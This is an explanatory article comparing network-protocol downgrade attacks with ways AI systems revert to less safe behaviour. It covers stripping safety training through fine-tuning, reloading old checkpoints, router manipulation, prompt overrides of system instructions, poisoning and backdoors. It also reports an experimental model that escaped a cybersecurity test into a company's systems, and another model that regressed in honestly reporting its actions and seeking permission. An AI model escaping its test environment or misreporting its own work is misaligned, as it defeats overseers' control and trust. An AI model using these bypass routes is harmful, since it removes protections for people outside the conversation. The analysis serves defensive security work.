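# Downgrade attacks that push AI systems back to earlier, less safe policies

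## How AI models are trained, released and replaced

A downgrade attack makes a computer system run in an older or weaker mode than the one it supports and should use. The attacker then has to get past only that mode's defences.

The term "downgrade attack" comes from network security. In *What's in a Downgrade?*, Alashwali and Rasmussen (2018) observed that network protocol designers tend to keep weak versions working, mainly so that older equipment can still connect. The *Downgrade Attack* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, extends the idea to outdated software features that lack newer security controls. The catalogue's *Modify System Image* entry describes attackers who install an old operating system on a network device because the old one has fewer defences.

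The comparison with downgrade attacks on network connections rests on two facts about AI. Developers add a model's safe behavior on top of earlier, less safe behavior, which may still be recoverable. They also tend to leave old models in service, or on public download sites, after better ones exist. The comparison is inexact in places, since two computers opening a connection agree on a numbered version and a language model's behavior has no such number. The meaning of the term is also unsettled. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) applies "downgrade attack" to AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) that drop a required protection while recovering from a failed step. In that case the model stays the same and only its plan gets weaker.

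### From raw text to a finished model

A language model is, roughly, a very large formula for predicting text. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The numbers inside the formula, called weights, set the strength of the connections among the model's many small processing units, and training adjusts them. Here, a model's "policy" means how it tends to respond across inputs with a given set of weights, not a written rule.

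Training begins with pretraining on a huge and varied body of text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the goal as finding weights θ that maximize the sum of log P_θ(x_t | x_<t) over all positions t, where x_t is the token at position t and x_<t is everything before it. In other words, the model should assign as high a probability as possible to each actual next token, given the tokens before it. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens.

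The result is a base model. It has learned a great deal about language and the world, but the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as generally not yet suited to practical applications. It continues a text in whatever way seems likely. Developers have not yet trained it to answer questions or to refuse any.

In instruction training, the next stage, developers collect examples of requests with good responses and train the base model to produce such responses. They then usually train it on preferences. In the standard version, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, people rank several responses to the same request, and a second model learns to predict those rankings. The developer then trains the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. A penalty usually keeps the language model from drifting too far from a reference copy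 of itself.

Safety training is the part of this later work that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or handle them with care. It rarely has a clear beginning and end, because developers can mix examples of refusals into the other training data. Developers also construct attacks on their own model and train it to withstand them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, calls this adversarial training.

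Each of these stages starts from the checkpoint, or saved set of weights, that the previous stage produced, as *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes for its own family of open models. A finished assistant is therefore a base model whose weights have been changed by later training.

When a developer publishes a model's checkpoints, researchers can measure how far the later training stages change its policy. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) did this for OLMo 3, an open family with one branch for ordinary assistance (Instruct) and another for step-by-step reasoning (Think). They put harmful requests from two test sets to twelve checkpoints and had another language model judge whether each final answer gave substantive help.

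| OLMo 3 checkpoint (7 billion weights) | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after training on example responses | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after training on example responses | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement had occurred by the end of training on example responses. The final Instruct model then did slightly worse than its predecessor on one test set and clearly worse on the other. An experimental variant outside the two main branches gave unsafe answers to 55.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests, well above the base model's rate. So an earlier model is usually less safe than its successor at the first step of training, but may not be at later steps.

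Latif and colleagues drew only one response per request, so small gaps between neighbouring stages are less trustworthy than the drop from the base model. They also counted an answer as unsafe only if it really helped with the request, so some of the base model's answers probably passed because they were useless, not because the model refused.

### Release and correction

Developers usually release a model to the public as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the model, such as GPT-5, from the system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and filters that block harmful content. Developers then monitor how people use the system and fix problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* stresses that in production, developers rarely train a model on preferences only once, because they keep revising the data and the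 safety rules.

Developers make most corrections by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. This avoids the cost of repeating pretraining, and several successive versions of a product can share the same base model. Eventually the developer replaces the model altogether, but the old one may stay available for customers who have built on it.

### What a person can change

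The easiest thing to change is the prompt, the text a model receives before it responds. A prompt does not change the model's weights and affects only its own conversation. It must fit within the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Context windows have grown a great deal. For example, Instella-MoE's developers pretrained it on stretches of about 4,000 tokens and later extended the window to about 64,000, roughly the length of a short novel.

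Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and so its policy in every later conversation. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, which takes a lot of hardware for a large model. Low-rank fine-tuning, often called LoRA, freezes the existing weights and learns a small correction to add to them. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, the tuned model uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin tables whose product has the same shape as W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, then B and A together hold about 65,000 numbers, compared with nearly 17 million in W.

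Developers and businesses use both kinds of fine-tuning every day for harmless purposes, such as adapting a model to legal drafting or to a language with few speakers. But fine-tuning can also weaken safety training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews a series of experiments, some using low-rank fine-tuning, and concludes that safety behaviour is shallow and easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights.

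### Safeguards inside the model and around it

Trained behaviour is a safeguard stored in the model's weights, so it is copied with them and changes when they change. Other safeguards are outside the model, in the software and the company that run it. Filters check inputs and outputs, monitors look for patterns of misuse across many conversations, and account rules let a provider limit or ban a customer.

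Safeguards within a model fail differently from those around it. Someone who talks a model out of a refusal may still run into an output filter, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends layering the two kinds. It rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks. For agents, the outer layer includes the agent's permissions and the closed-off environment it works in. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* quotes Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, as saying that "safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model".

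The safeguards a person can change depend on how they access the model. With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's computers and the user sends requests through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights. The safety report distinguishes seven levels between fully closed and fully open, but four are enough here.

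| Access | What a person can change | What the provider still controls |
|---|---|---|
| App | The prompt; sometimes the choice of model | Weights, filters, accounts |
| API | The prompt, standing instructions, usually the model version | Weights, its own filters, accounts |
| API with fine-tuning | The same, plus the weights indirectly, through training examples | Which examples it accepts, filters, accounts, whether the tuned model stays online |
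| Open weights | Weights, instructions, filters, all the surrounding software | Licence terms, but no technical control over copies already downloaded |

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) worry most about the last row. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models. A provider that hosts its model can watch for abuse, close accounts, send a fix to every user at once and roll back a bad release. A developer that publishes the weights gives up all of these controls and cannot reverse the decision. Its fixes reach only the downstream developers who choose to install them.

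Skill and money still limit what people do with open weights. Tse and colleagues expect ordinary users to run models unmodified, skilled developers to manage low-rank fine-tuning on a single machine, and only professional teams to retrain a model fully. But they also point out that one capable group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download.

Hosting a model does not fully protect its safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) reported that fine-tuning removed safeguards from a hosted OpenAI model about as easily as from an open Meta model, and suggested that offering fine-tuning brings a closed model's risk profile closer to an open model's. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights does not fix the more basic weakness, since most commercial providers also offer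 fine-tuning. The argument is right about the weakness but understates the control that providers keep over hosted models. A provider can inspect the training examples and switch off the tuned model, but nobody can do either once the model is a file on someone else's disk.

People also have legitimate reasons to want fewer restrictions, so choosing a less restricted model is not in itself an attack. When an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026 and got into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models. Hall reports that these models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model instead.

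### Earlier policies that may remain within reach

A current system can have several earlier or weaker policies within reach. Which ones a person can get to depends on the kind of access they have.

1. The base model's behaviour. For some open models no attack is necessary, because the base model is itself a public download; Instella-MoE's developers published weights from every major training stage. The base of a closed model stays with its developer, and an outsider can at most push the finished model towards similar behaviour.

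2. An earlier snapshot, meaning one saved and dated version of the weights. Old snapshots stay around for a long time. The researchers behind *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) downloaded base and intermediate versions from several open families in the autumn of 2026, among them a Zephyr model first published in 2023, and met no access restrictions. An older snapshot is not always the weaker one: *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that resistance to attack rose markedly from one model to its successor and then mostly fell back in a minor update.

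3. The behaviour before the developer corrected a known flaw. Researchers in 2023 found that GPT-4's safeguards held up much less well in some languages than in English. By late 2025, according to *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), the pattern had stopped being universal: it persisted in GPT-5.1, while Claude 4.5 Opus did better in Hausa than in English. The paper's explanation, that developers had trained on the earlier findings, is a guess, though a plausible one. Where a correction of this sort consists of a little extra training, the uncorrected policy may not be far away.

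4. A weaker model in the same product. At its launch in August 2025, GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a set of models behind a router, the component that decides which of them answers a request, as Fortune (2025) reported. SecurityWeek's *GPT-5 Has a Vulnerability* raised the concern that the model answering might be an older or less safe one than the user expected.

5. The model without its outer filters. Here the weights and the trained policy stay exactly as they were, and the system as a whole gets weaker. On a hosted service the provider would have to fail or be fooled for this to happen. With open weights it is the ordinary starting point, because the filters on the developer's own service do not come with the download unless the developer publishes them separately and the new operator decides to run them.

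## Downgrade attacks in network security and how they were closed

Network protocols have kept old, weak modes available since the mid-1990s, so engineers have had about thirty years to learn which protections against downgrades work. Most of that experience comes from Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". It lets a client, such as a browser, communicate privately with a server over a network that neither controls. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) sets out the current standard, which is designed to prevent eavesdropping, tampering and message forgery.

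*On Downgrade Attacks in the TLS Protocol* (Alashwali, 2016) traces TLS back to Netscape, the maker of an early browser, which released SSL 2.0 in late 1994 and SSL 3.0 in 1995. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, took over and issued TLS 1.0 in 1999, TLS 1.1 in 2006 and TLS 1.2 in 2008. TLS 1.3 followed in 2018. Clients and servers commonly support several of these versions at once.

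### How a client and a server agree

The two computers settle on a version and a set of algorithms in an opening exchange called the handshake. In TLS 1.2 it usually goes like this:

1. The client sends the highest version it supports, a random number and a list of cipher suites in order of preference. A cipher suite is a named bundle of algorithms for exchanging keys, encrypting data and detecting changes to it.
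2. The server replies with its choice of version and cipher suite and a random number of its own.
3. The server sends a certificate, which ties its name to a public key, and a signed message containing its half of the key exchange.
4. The client sends its half. Both sides now compute the same secret and derive encryption keys from it.
5. Each side sends a "Finished" message. This contains a checksum, keyed with the secret, over all the handshake messages as that side saw them. If someone altered a message on the way, the two records differ and the checksum fails.

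The key exchange often uses the Diffie–Hellman method. The server chooses a prime number p, a base g and a private number b, and sends g^b mod p, the remainder after dividing g^b by p. The client picks a private number a and sends g^a mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own private number, modulo p, and both get g^(ab) mod p. With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, the client sends 8, the server sends 19, and both get 2. An eavesdropper who sees 8 and 19 has to work out a or b from them, a calculation called a discrete logarithm. This is trivial for p = 23 but far beyond any published computation for a well-chosen 2,048-bit prime.

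The Finished messages check the negotiation with checksums, but the key for those checksums comes from the shared secret, and the strength of that secret depends on the cipher suite the server chose. If the negotiation produces a weak mode, the check on it is weak too.

### Logjam

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong cryptography, so the protocol's designers included deliberately weak "export-grade" cipher suites. For Diffie–Hellman, these capped the prime at 512 bits. The restrictions later lapsed, but many servers kept accepting the weak suites to support old clients. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) found that 8.4% of 539,000 popular secure websites scanned in March 2015 still accepted export-grade Diffie–Hellman. Modern browsers never requested it, so the remaining support looked harmless.

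Researchers found that attackers could exploit servers' continued support for export-grade cipher suites, and named the attack Logjam. The client offers only strong cipher suites, but an attacker between the two computers replaces that offer with an export-grade suite. The server accepts the weak suite and sends a 512-bit prime. The attacker then edits the server's reply so that it names a strong suite from the client's original list.

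The server's signature does not expose the swap because it covers only the two random numbers, the prime, the base and the server's public value, not the cipher suite. An export-grade key-exchange message also has the same format as a strong one. The client therefore finds a valid signature on what looks like an ordinary, if rather small, prime and continues the handshake.

By now the client and the server have different records of the handshake, so the Finished checksums should fail. But the key for those checksums comes from the 512-bit exchange. An attacker who can break that exchange before the client times out can forge a Finished message that matches the client's record, then read and change everything that follows.

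The remaining obstacle was speed, which attackers could overcome because many servers shared the same primes. Nearly all the work of computing a discrete logarithm depends only on the prime, so it can be done once and reused for every connection that uses that prime. Of the popular sites that accepted export-grade Diffie–Hellman, 92% used one of two primes. After a week of computing for each prime, Adrian and colleagues could break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds.

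Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes, and Google Chrome dropped this form of Diffie–Hellman entirely. Adrian and colleagues also told server operators to disable the export-grade suites. Either change stops Logjam, which works only if the server accepts export-grade suites and the client accepts a short prime.

### POODLE and unencrypted mail

POODLE, an attack from 2014, exploited the way browsers handled failed connections. Some old servers failed when a client announced a version they did not know, instead of answering with a lower one. Browser makers worked around this by making browsers retry with an older version after a failure. An attacker could therefore block the first attempts until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, without editing any messages. As Alashwali and Rasmussen explain, a flaw in how SSL 3.0 pads data then let the attacker decrypt parts of the traffic,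 such as the cookies that keep a user logged in.

The Finished checksums don't help here because every retry is a new handshake, and both sides have the same record of it. The browser's decision to retry with an older version happened outside the protocol, so the checksums did not cover it. Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues (2016) observe in *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* that developers tend to build such improvised fallbacks when a protocol's own negotiation is not flexible enough.

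Email between servers can lose its encryption. Mail servers first connect in plain text, and one of them then sends a command called STARTTLS to switch to TLS. Many servers treat the switch as optional and send the mail unencrypted if it fails for any reason. Engineers call this "failing open", because the system keeps working at the expense of security. An attacker can therefore force the mail into plain text just by corrupting the command. Alashwali and Rasmussen cite a measurement study that found corrupted STARTTLS commands affecting more than 41,000 mail servers.

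### Sorting fifteen attacks

Alashwali and Rasmussen compared fifteen published attacks, from SSL 2.0 to a draft of TLS 1.3, and described each by four properties.

- The element is the negotiated item that the attacker changes or removes. It can be an algorithm, a protocol version or the whole layer of encryption.
- The vulnerability is the flaw that makes the attack possible. An implementation flaw is a fault in a particular program. A design flaw is in the specification, so even a perfect program has it. A trust-model flaw is in the arrangement of parties and keys around the protocol.
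- The method is what the attacker does to the messages: modify them, drop them or inject new ones.
- The damage is "broken" if the attacker can defeat secrecy, authentication or integrity. It is "weakened" if the parties end up in a less preferred mode that nobody has broken yet.

| Attack | Element | Vulnerability | Method | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logjam | Algorithm | Design | Modification | Broken |
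| FREAK | Algorithm | Implementation | Modification | Broken |
| DROWN (one variant) | Algorithm | Trust model | Modification | Broken |
| POODLE | Version | Implementation | Dropping | Broken |
| STARTTLS removal | Layer | Design | Modification | Broken |
| Forward secrecy rollback | Algorithm | Implementation | Dropping | Weakened |
| HelloRetry downgrade | Algorithm | Design | Injection | Weakened |

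FREAK closely resembles Logjam but targets RSA, a different way of exchanging keys. It also needs a faulty client that accepts an export-grade key it did not request. Updating the client fixes FREAK, whereas Logjam worked even against programs that followed the specification exactly.

DROWN differs from the other attacks because the weak mode can be on another machine. Some operators used the same RSA key for a modern server and for an old one that still ran SSL 2.0. In the variant that Alashwali and Rasmussen classify, the attacker pushes a modern connection into RSA key exchange and then uses the old server to recover the connection's secret. The attack works even if the modern server's key is strong. An operator who checks only the modern server's settings will miss the problem.

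Alashwali and Rasmussen count thirteen of the fifteen attacks as "broken", which probably overstates the danger a little because they mostly assumed the worst case for the nine attacks that had no working implementation. Seven of those nine were theoretical and two came from measurements of real traffic. But researchers had built the other six, and five of them did break a main security guarantee.

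### Authenticating the whole negotiation

SSL 2.0 did not check the handshake for tampering, so an attacker could cut the client's list of cipher suites down to the weakest one. SSL 3.0 added checksums of the handshake to its Finished messages to prevent this. But many servers still accepted SSL 2.0, so an attacker could avoid the check by changing the version number in the client's first message. The Logjam attack later defeated the check even on connections that used it.

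TLS 1.3 protects the negotiation with a different key. The server uses its long-term certificate key, which does not depend on the negotiation's outcome, to sign a hash (a short fingerprint) of the handshake so far, including the client's offer and the server's choice. If an attacker alters the offer, the signature no longer matches what the client sent, and breaking a weak key exchange does not help the attacker forge a new signature.

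This works only if the hash and the signature are strong. In TLS 1.0 and 1.1, the integrity of the handshake depends on SHA-1, an old hash function. *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021) estimates that a downgrade attack on the handshake would take 2^77 operations, well below what cryptographers now accept as safe.

Bhargavan and colleagues turned the goal into a formal definition. Each party has a configuration, roughly the list of modes it supports and prefers. A function Nego takes the two configurations, c and c′, and returns the mode that the parties would agree on if nobody interfered. A session counts as downgraded if it completes in a mode m and

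m ≠ Nego(c, c′).

A protocol is downgrade secure if an attacker who controls the network has only a negligible chance of making a session complete in a different mode from the one Nego returns. In Logjam, for instance, Nego returns a strong mode because the client supports nothing else, yet the session completes with a 512-bit prime. The definition applies only to pairs of configurations that the protocol is supposed to protect, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how many pairs that includes. In SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, a party that insists on honest keys and strong signatures is protected whatever else the other side supports, but a TLS 1.2 client is not protected when the server supports weak Diffie–Hellman.

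FREAK violates a simpler requirement, which Bhargavan and colleagues call negotiation correctness. Under this requirement, a party's sessions should never use a mode that the party has disabled.

They also proved that if a protocol is downgrade secure, weak modes that the parties would never choose on their own do not endanger authentication, even under attack. In theory, then, a system can keep an old mode safely. But if both parties accept a completely insecure mode, no cryptographic technique can stop an attacker from pushing them into it, because the attacker can forge whatever check that mode contains.

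### Marking a fallback

Signing the handshake does not help against POODLE, because every retry is a genuine handshake in an old version. *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015), which the IETF published as RFC 7507, proposed a signal for this case. When a client retries with an older version, it adds a special entry, which does not stand for a real algorithm, to its list of cipher suites. The entry signals to the server that the client is falling back from a higher version it supports. If the server also supports a higher version, something must have gone wrong with the earlier attempts, so the server ends the connection with an "inappropriate fallback" alert. An old server ignores the unfamiliar entry and continues the handshake.

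The alert does not prove an attack, since a bad network connection can also make the first attempt fail. Moeller and Langley recommended the signal but did not require it. They accepted that a client might leave it out while a new version was still causing connection problems, but warned that doing so makes downgrade attacks possible. The signal also relies on the older version's handshake check to stop an attacker from deleting it.

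TLS 1.3 replaced the signal with a marker inside the server's random number. When a server that supports TLS 1.3 negotiates an older version, it sets the last eight bytes of that number to a fixed value. A client that also supports TLS 1.3 ends the connection if it sees that value. The TLS 1.2 signature already covered the random numbers, though not the cipher suite that was changed in Logjam, so an attacker cannot erase the marker without invalidating the signature.

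Bhargavan and colleagues helped design the marker after finding that a draft of TLS 1.3, despite its full signature, still allowed downgrades to TLS 1.2. They proved that with the marker and a second repair, which stopped the handshake record from restarting after a retry, a client supporting TLS 1.0 to 1.3 is as safe from downgrades as one supporting only TLS 1.3. The proof assumes that both sides have the repairs and use Diffie–Hellman. In the older RSA key exchange, the server does not sign its random number, so the marker is unprotected.

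Adding protection to an old protocol can also create a new weakness. In an earlier defence, clients using RSA put their highest version number inside the encrypted secret so that the server could compare it with the version in the unencrypted message. According to Bhargavan and colleagues, many servers revealed whether the two matched, and attackers could use this information to decrypt the secret.

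### Removing old versions

In March 2021 the IETF banned TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in RFC 8996 (Moriarty and Farrell). A program that receives an offer of either version must now refuse it and close the connection. The ban also made the fallback signal obsolete, because the only downgrade left was from TLS 1.3 to 1.2, and every program that supports TLS 1.3 also supports the marker.

Moriarty and Farrell give practical as well as cryptographic reasons for the ban. Supporting four versions makes configuration mistakes more likely, and developers may not repair new flaws in old libraries. But removing old versions disconnects devices that cannot run TLS 1.2, which helps to explain why the ban came thirteen years after that version's release. In 2016 Bhargavan and colleagues reported that 10% of web servers still supported SSL 2.0, more than two decades after its release.

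The move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, has reopened the problem because many systems must support both old and new methods for years. *Post-Quantum Migration of Wi-Fi Key Establishment* (2026) describes an attacker who hides a network's support for the new method, records the weaker connection and waits for a quantum computer to decrypt it. In its default configuration, the prototype does not detect this attack. The paper proposes protections, but a device joining a network for the first time remains exposed because nothing yet authenticates the network's announcements.

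Other designers try to avoid relying on the surrounding protocol for protection. *Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment* (2026) includes the record of the negotiation in the key calculation, so that protection holds even where the protocol has none of its own. *A Hybrid Post-Quantum Encryption Architecture with Self-Hosted Key Management* (2026) offers only one method, on the grounds that an attacker then has nothing weaker to force. This is the cleanest solution, but it suits a closed system in which one organisation controls every client rather than a public website, which cannot choose its visitors' software.

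### Old software with a valid signature

An attacker can downgrade a device's software without forging or altering anything. The developer signs every release, and the device checks the signature before installing the release. The signature proves who made the release, but not that it is the latest one. If an old release has a flaw that the developer has since fixed, its signature is still valid, so an attacker can restore the flaw by getting the device to reinstall that release.

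The Update Framework, an open specification for secure update systems, deals with this by having the developer sign information about which releases are current. That information carries a version number and an expiry date. The device stores the highest version number it has received and rejects anything lower. The expiry date helps against a different attack, in which someone withholds news of updates to keep the device on an old release.

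Verified boot applies a similar rule each time a device starts. In Android's version, each system image contains a rollback number, and the device keeps a minimum in storage that is hard to tamper with. The device will not start an image whose number is below that minimum. The protection works only if the manufacturer raises the number after fixing a serious flaw. Raising it also prevents owners from returning to an older release for innocent reasons, such as a bug in the new one.

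Downgrade protection that covers only some components can leave the rest open to attack. In August 2024 Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, presented an attack called Windows Downdate. He found that someone who already had administrator rights could use Windows' own update process to replace current system components with genuine older ones that had known flaws. Windows still reported that it was fully up to date, so the owner and ordinary security tools were unlikely to notice the change. Microsoft later provided a policy that blocks the return of some of the outdated components.

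### Four lessons

The history supports four rules, each of which a tester can check on a particular system.

1. The weakest supported mode sets the security level, unless a check that does not depend on that mode protects the choice. To test this, list every mode the system accepts, including those on other machines that share its keys, and ask what an attacker could do in the worst one.
2. The system must authenticate the choice of mode. Change any part of the offer or the reply in transit, and the connection should fail.
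3. Fallback must be visible. Block the preferred mode, and the system should either stop or report that it is running in a weaker one.
4. Old modes must go. Request a retired version, even one with a valid signature, and the system should refuse it.

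## What counts as a downgrade of an AI system

Bhargavan and colleagues judge a network connection against the mode that the two computers would have chosen with no attacker present. An AI system needs a similar baseline, but no formula returns the policy that a model ought to follow. The closest substitute is the intention of the person or organisation responsible for the system. That suggests a working definition:

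A downgrade occurs when an AI system switches to a less safe policy against the intention of whoever is responsible for the system. The less safe policy may predate the intended one or exist alongside it.

A downgrade attack is a downgrade that someone causes on purpose. In symbols, let P be the policy that the responsible party intends, Q the policy that actually responds, E the set of earlier and parallel policies, and h the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that a policy helps with. A downgrade has occurred if

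Q ≠ P, Q ∈ E and h(Q) > h(P).

Every safety failure would count as a downgrade without the condition Q ∈ E, and a return to an older model that behaves better would count as one without the condition h(Q) > h(P).

### Jailbreaks, poisoning and backdoors

MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak* entry covers any way of making a model ignore or get around its safety behaviour, whether through prompts or through changes to its weights or safety mechanisms. This defines a jailbreak by its result, whereas a downgrade also depends on whether the resulting behaviour comes from an earlier, less safe policy. Most downgrade attacks on models are therefore jailbreaks, but many jailbreaks don't involve a downgrade. If a harmful request gets through because its wording is unlike anything in the safety training, the intended policy may have been in effect but failed to cover that request. It is often hard to tell from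 outside whether a model's policy has such a gap or the model has reverted towards its base behaviour.

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which as few as 250 malicious documents made a model produce undesired outputs to particular prompts. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that causes specific behaviour under certain conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes backdoors as one possible result of tampering with a model's development. Data poisoning and backdoors normally add behaviour that no earlier version had. Fine-tuning can also add new behaviour, as in emergent misalignment, where narrow training makes a model behave worse on unrelated subjects.

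The definition excludes the agents in *The Detour Is the Danger* and *Nothing Breaks* (2026) because their policies stay the same. The agents in *Nothing Breaks* chose weaker encryption after reading misleading advice.

### The argument from protocols

The case for applying the lessons of protocol design to AI has four premises:

1. An earlier, less safe policy still exists.
2. Something that an attacker can influence decides which policy acts.
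3. Nothing authenticates that decision.
4. People who rely on the system cannot easily see the change.

If all four premises hold, an AI system is in much the same position as a web server that still accepts export-grade encryption, and similar remedies should help. But some premises are better supported than others, and some hold only for certain routes.

### Versions and degrees

The first premise, that the earlier policy still exists, is true for old snapshots, published base models and weaker models in the same product. It is more doubtful when the earlier policy is supposed to survive in the finished model's own weights, because nobody can locate it there. Only experiments can settle whether it survives.

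One objection to comparing AI systems with protocols is that AI behaviour varies by degree rather than in distinct versions. Models also do not improve steadily from one version to the next. *JevBreak* (2026) found that a newer version of one system resisted 107 attacks that had broken its predecessor, but fell to 57 that the predecessor had resisted. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model had got worse at telling users honestly what it had done and at asking permission before acting.

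To tell whether a switch from one policy to another is a downgrade, someone has to test both on the requests that matter. The same switch could be a downgrade for one kind of request and an improvement for another. This is less simple than comparing version numbers, but network security also has degrees, since one cipher suite can be weaker than another before anyone has broken either.

A harder objection to answer is that a tampered model may match no earlier state. Fine-tuning does not restore the base model. The fine-tuned model may keep the assistant's fluent, helpful manner and lose only some of its refusals, in which case the strict condition Q ∈ E fails.

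A looser test is whether the model's new failures are mostly ones the earlier model also had. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful requests, the intended model helps with 4 and the base model with 39, including those 4. A tampered copy helps with 30, again including the 4, so it has 26 new failures. The base model helped with 35 of the 96 requests that the intended model refuses, so by chance nine or ten of the 26 would also be failures of the base model. If 24 of them are, the copy has probably reverted part of the way to the base model, but if only 8 are, the tampering has changed it in some other way.

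Even 24 would not be proof, because some requests are borderline and any weakened model would probably comply with those first. But the test allows for partial downgrades, which the definition must include to cover fine-tuning.

### Selection without negotiation

Two computers exchange messages to choose a mode, but a single language model does not. Some AI products do make an explicit choice, however. Software that calls an API names the model to use, and a router picks a model for each request. *RerouteGuard* (2026) tested several routers and found that outsiders could influence which model answered. A downgrade also does not always require negotiation, since POODLE exploited only the browser's own retries.

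The second premise is weakest for prompts. A long prompt changes the input to the same weights rather than picking a stored policy from a list. No separate component decides which policy acts, so "which policy acts" only describes the output. Someone who thinks of a downgrade as a choice between modes could reasonably refuse to call this a downgrade.

The third premise, by contrast, is strongest for prompts. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, point out that the developer's standing instructions and the user's text reach the model as one string with no strict boundary between them, so anything the user writes can work as an instruction. They compare this to memory corruption attacks, in which a program can end up treating an attacker's data as code. They report that one stock phrase could override the standing instructions of OpenAI's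 leading models for 22 months, until July 2024.

OpenAI responded by training models to prioritize some sources of instructions over others. Williams-King and colleagues report that jailbreaks continued to exploit the confusion between sources. This training makes a model less likely to follow the wrong source, whereas a signature check rejects forged messages. Developers can sign a file of weights so that others can confirm they have the right version, but the signature doesn't show how that version will respond to a particular prompt.

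### When the attacker owns the model

Alashwali and Rasmussen assume the attacker is an outsider who can read, change, drop or inject messages between two honest computers. With an AI system, the attacker may be one of the parties: the user who writes the prompt, the customer who supplies training examples or the owner of the disk that holds the weights.

Security practice already covers some of this. MITRE ATT&CK includes downgrades by attackers who are already inside a system. They may run an old version of PowerShell, a Windows command tool, because, unlike newer versions, it can't record the scripts it runs. In the FrostyGoop incident, attackers downgraded the built-in software on their victims' devices to make it harder to see what was happening on them.

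Those attacks still had a victim who relied on the machine, but a person who downloads a model and strips its safeguards for private use is user, operator and attacker at once. This is a downgrade if judged by the developer's intention, but not by the operator's, since the system is working as the operator planned. The developer's intention seems the better standard here, because many of the people the safeguards protect are outside the conversation, such as the target of a fraud.

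The remedies differ, though. Authentication protects honest parties from an outsider, but it doesn't help when the person checking the signature wants the old version. The nearest precedent is the minimum version number in verified boot, but an ordinary computer that loads a model from its own disk has no such check.

### Seeing the change

Providers have sometimes deliberately hidden a change of model. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a case involving Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic revealed in the model's system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures, that it would silently send some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. After researchers complained, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the switch visible that same week.

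Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for its Opus 5 and 5.5 models, says users will see a notice of each switch and a label naming the model that answered. On the API, developers have to request automatic fallback, and Anthropic marks the response when a fallback occurs. OpenAI tells users when some cybersecurity and biology requests need additional checks and offers a retry with a faster, possibly less capable model.

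A provider can therefore make the fourth premise false for its own switches between models. But a label only names a model and does not measure its conduct, so it stays the same if someone alters the weights or a prompt shifts the policy for one conversation. The person relying on an answer may also never see the label, for example when a business passes the answer on to its customers.

How much of the experience with protocols carries over to AI systems depends most on the first premise. Bhargavan and colleagues want protocols in which deactivating the configurations that lead to a mode is enough to prevent an attack on that mode. A provider can deactivate an old model on its own servers, but nobody knows how to deactivate base-model behaviour inside a finished model. For that behaviour, the advice to remove old modes gives a goal but no method.

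### Security added afterwards

Williams-King and colleagues attribute part of the problem to developers adding safety only after pretraining, using fine-tuning examples that can cover only a small share of possible inputs. They compare this to BGP, the system networks use to exchange information about which internet addresses they can reach. BGP has no built-in authentication, so a network can announce a route to addresses it does not own and take the traffic meant for them. Redesigning BGP now would be very expensive, so engineers have to build secure layers on top of it.

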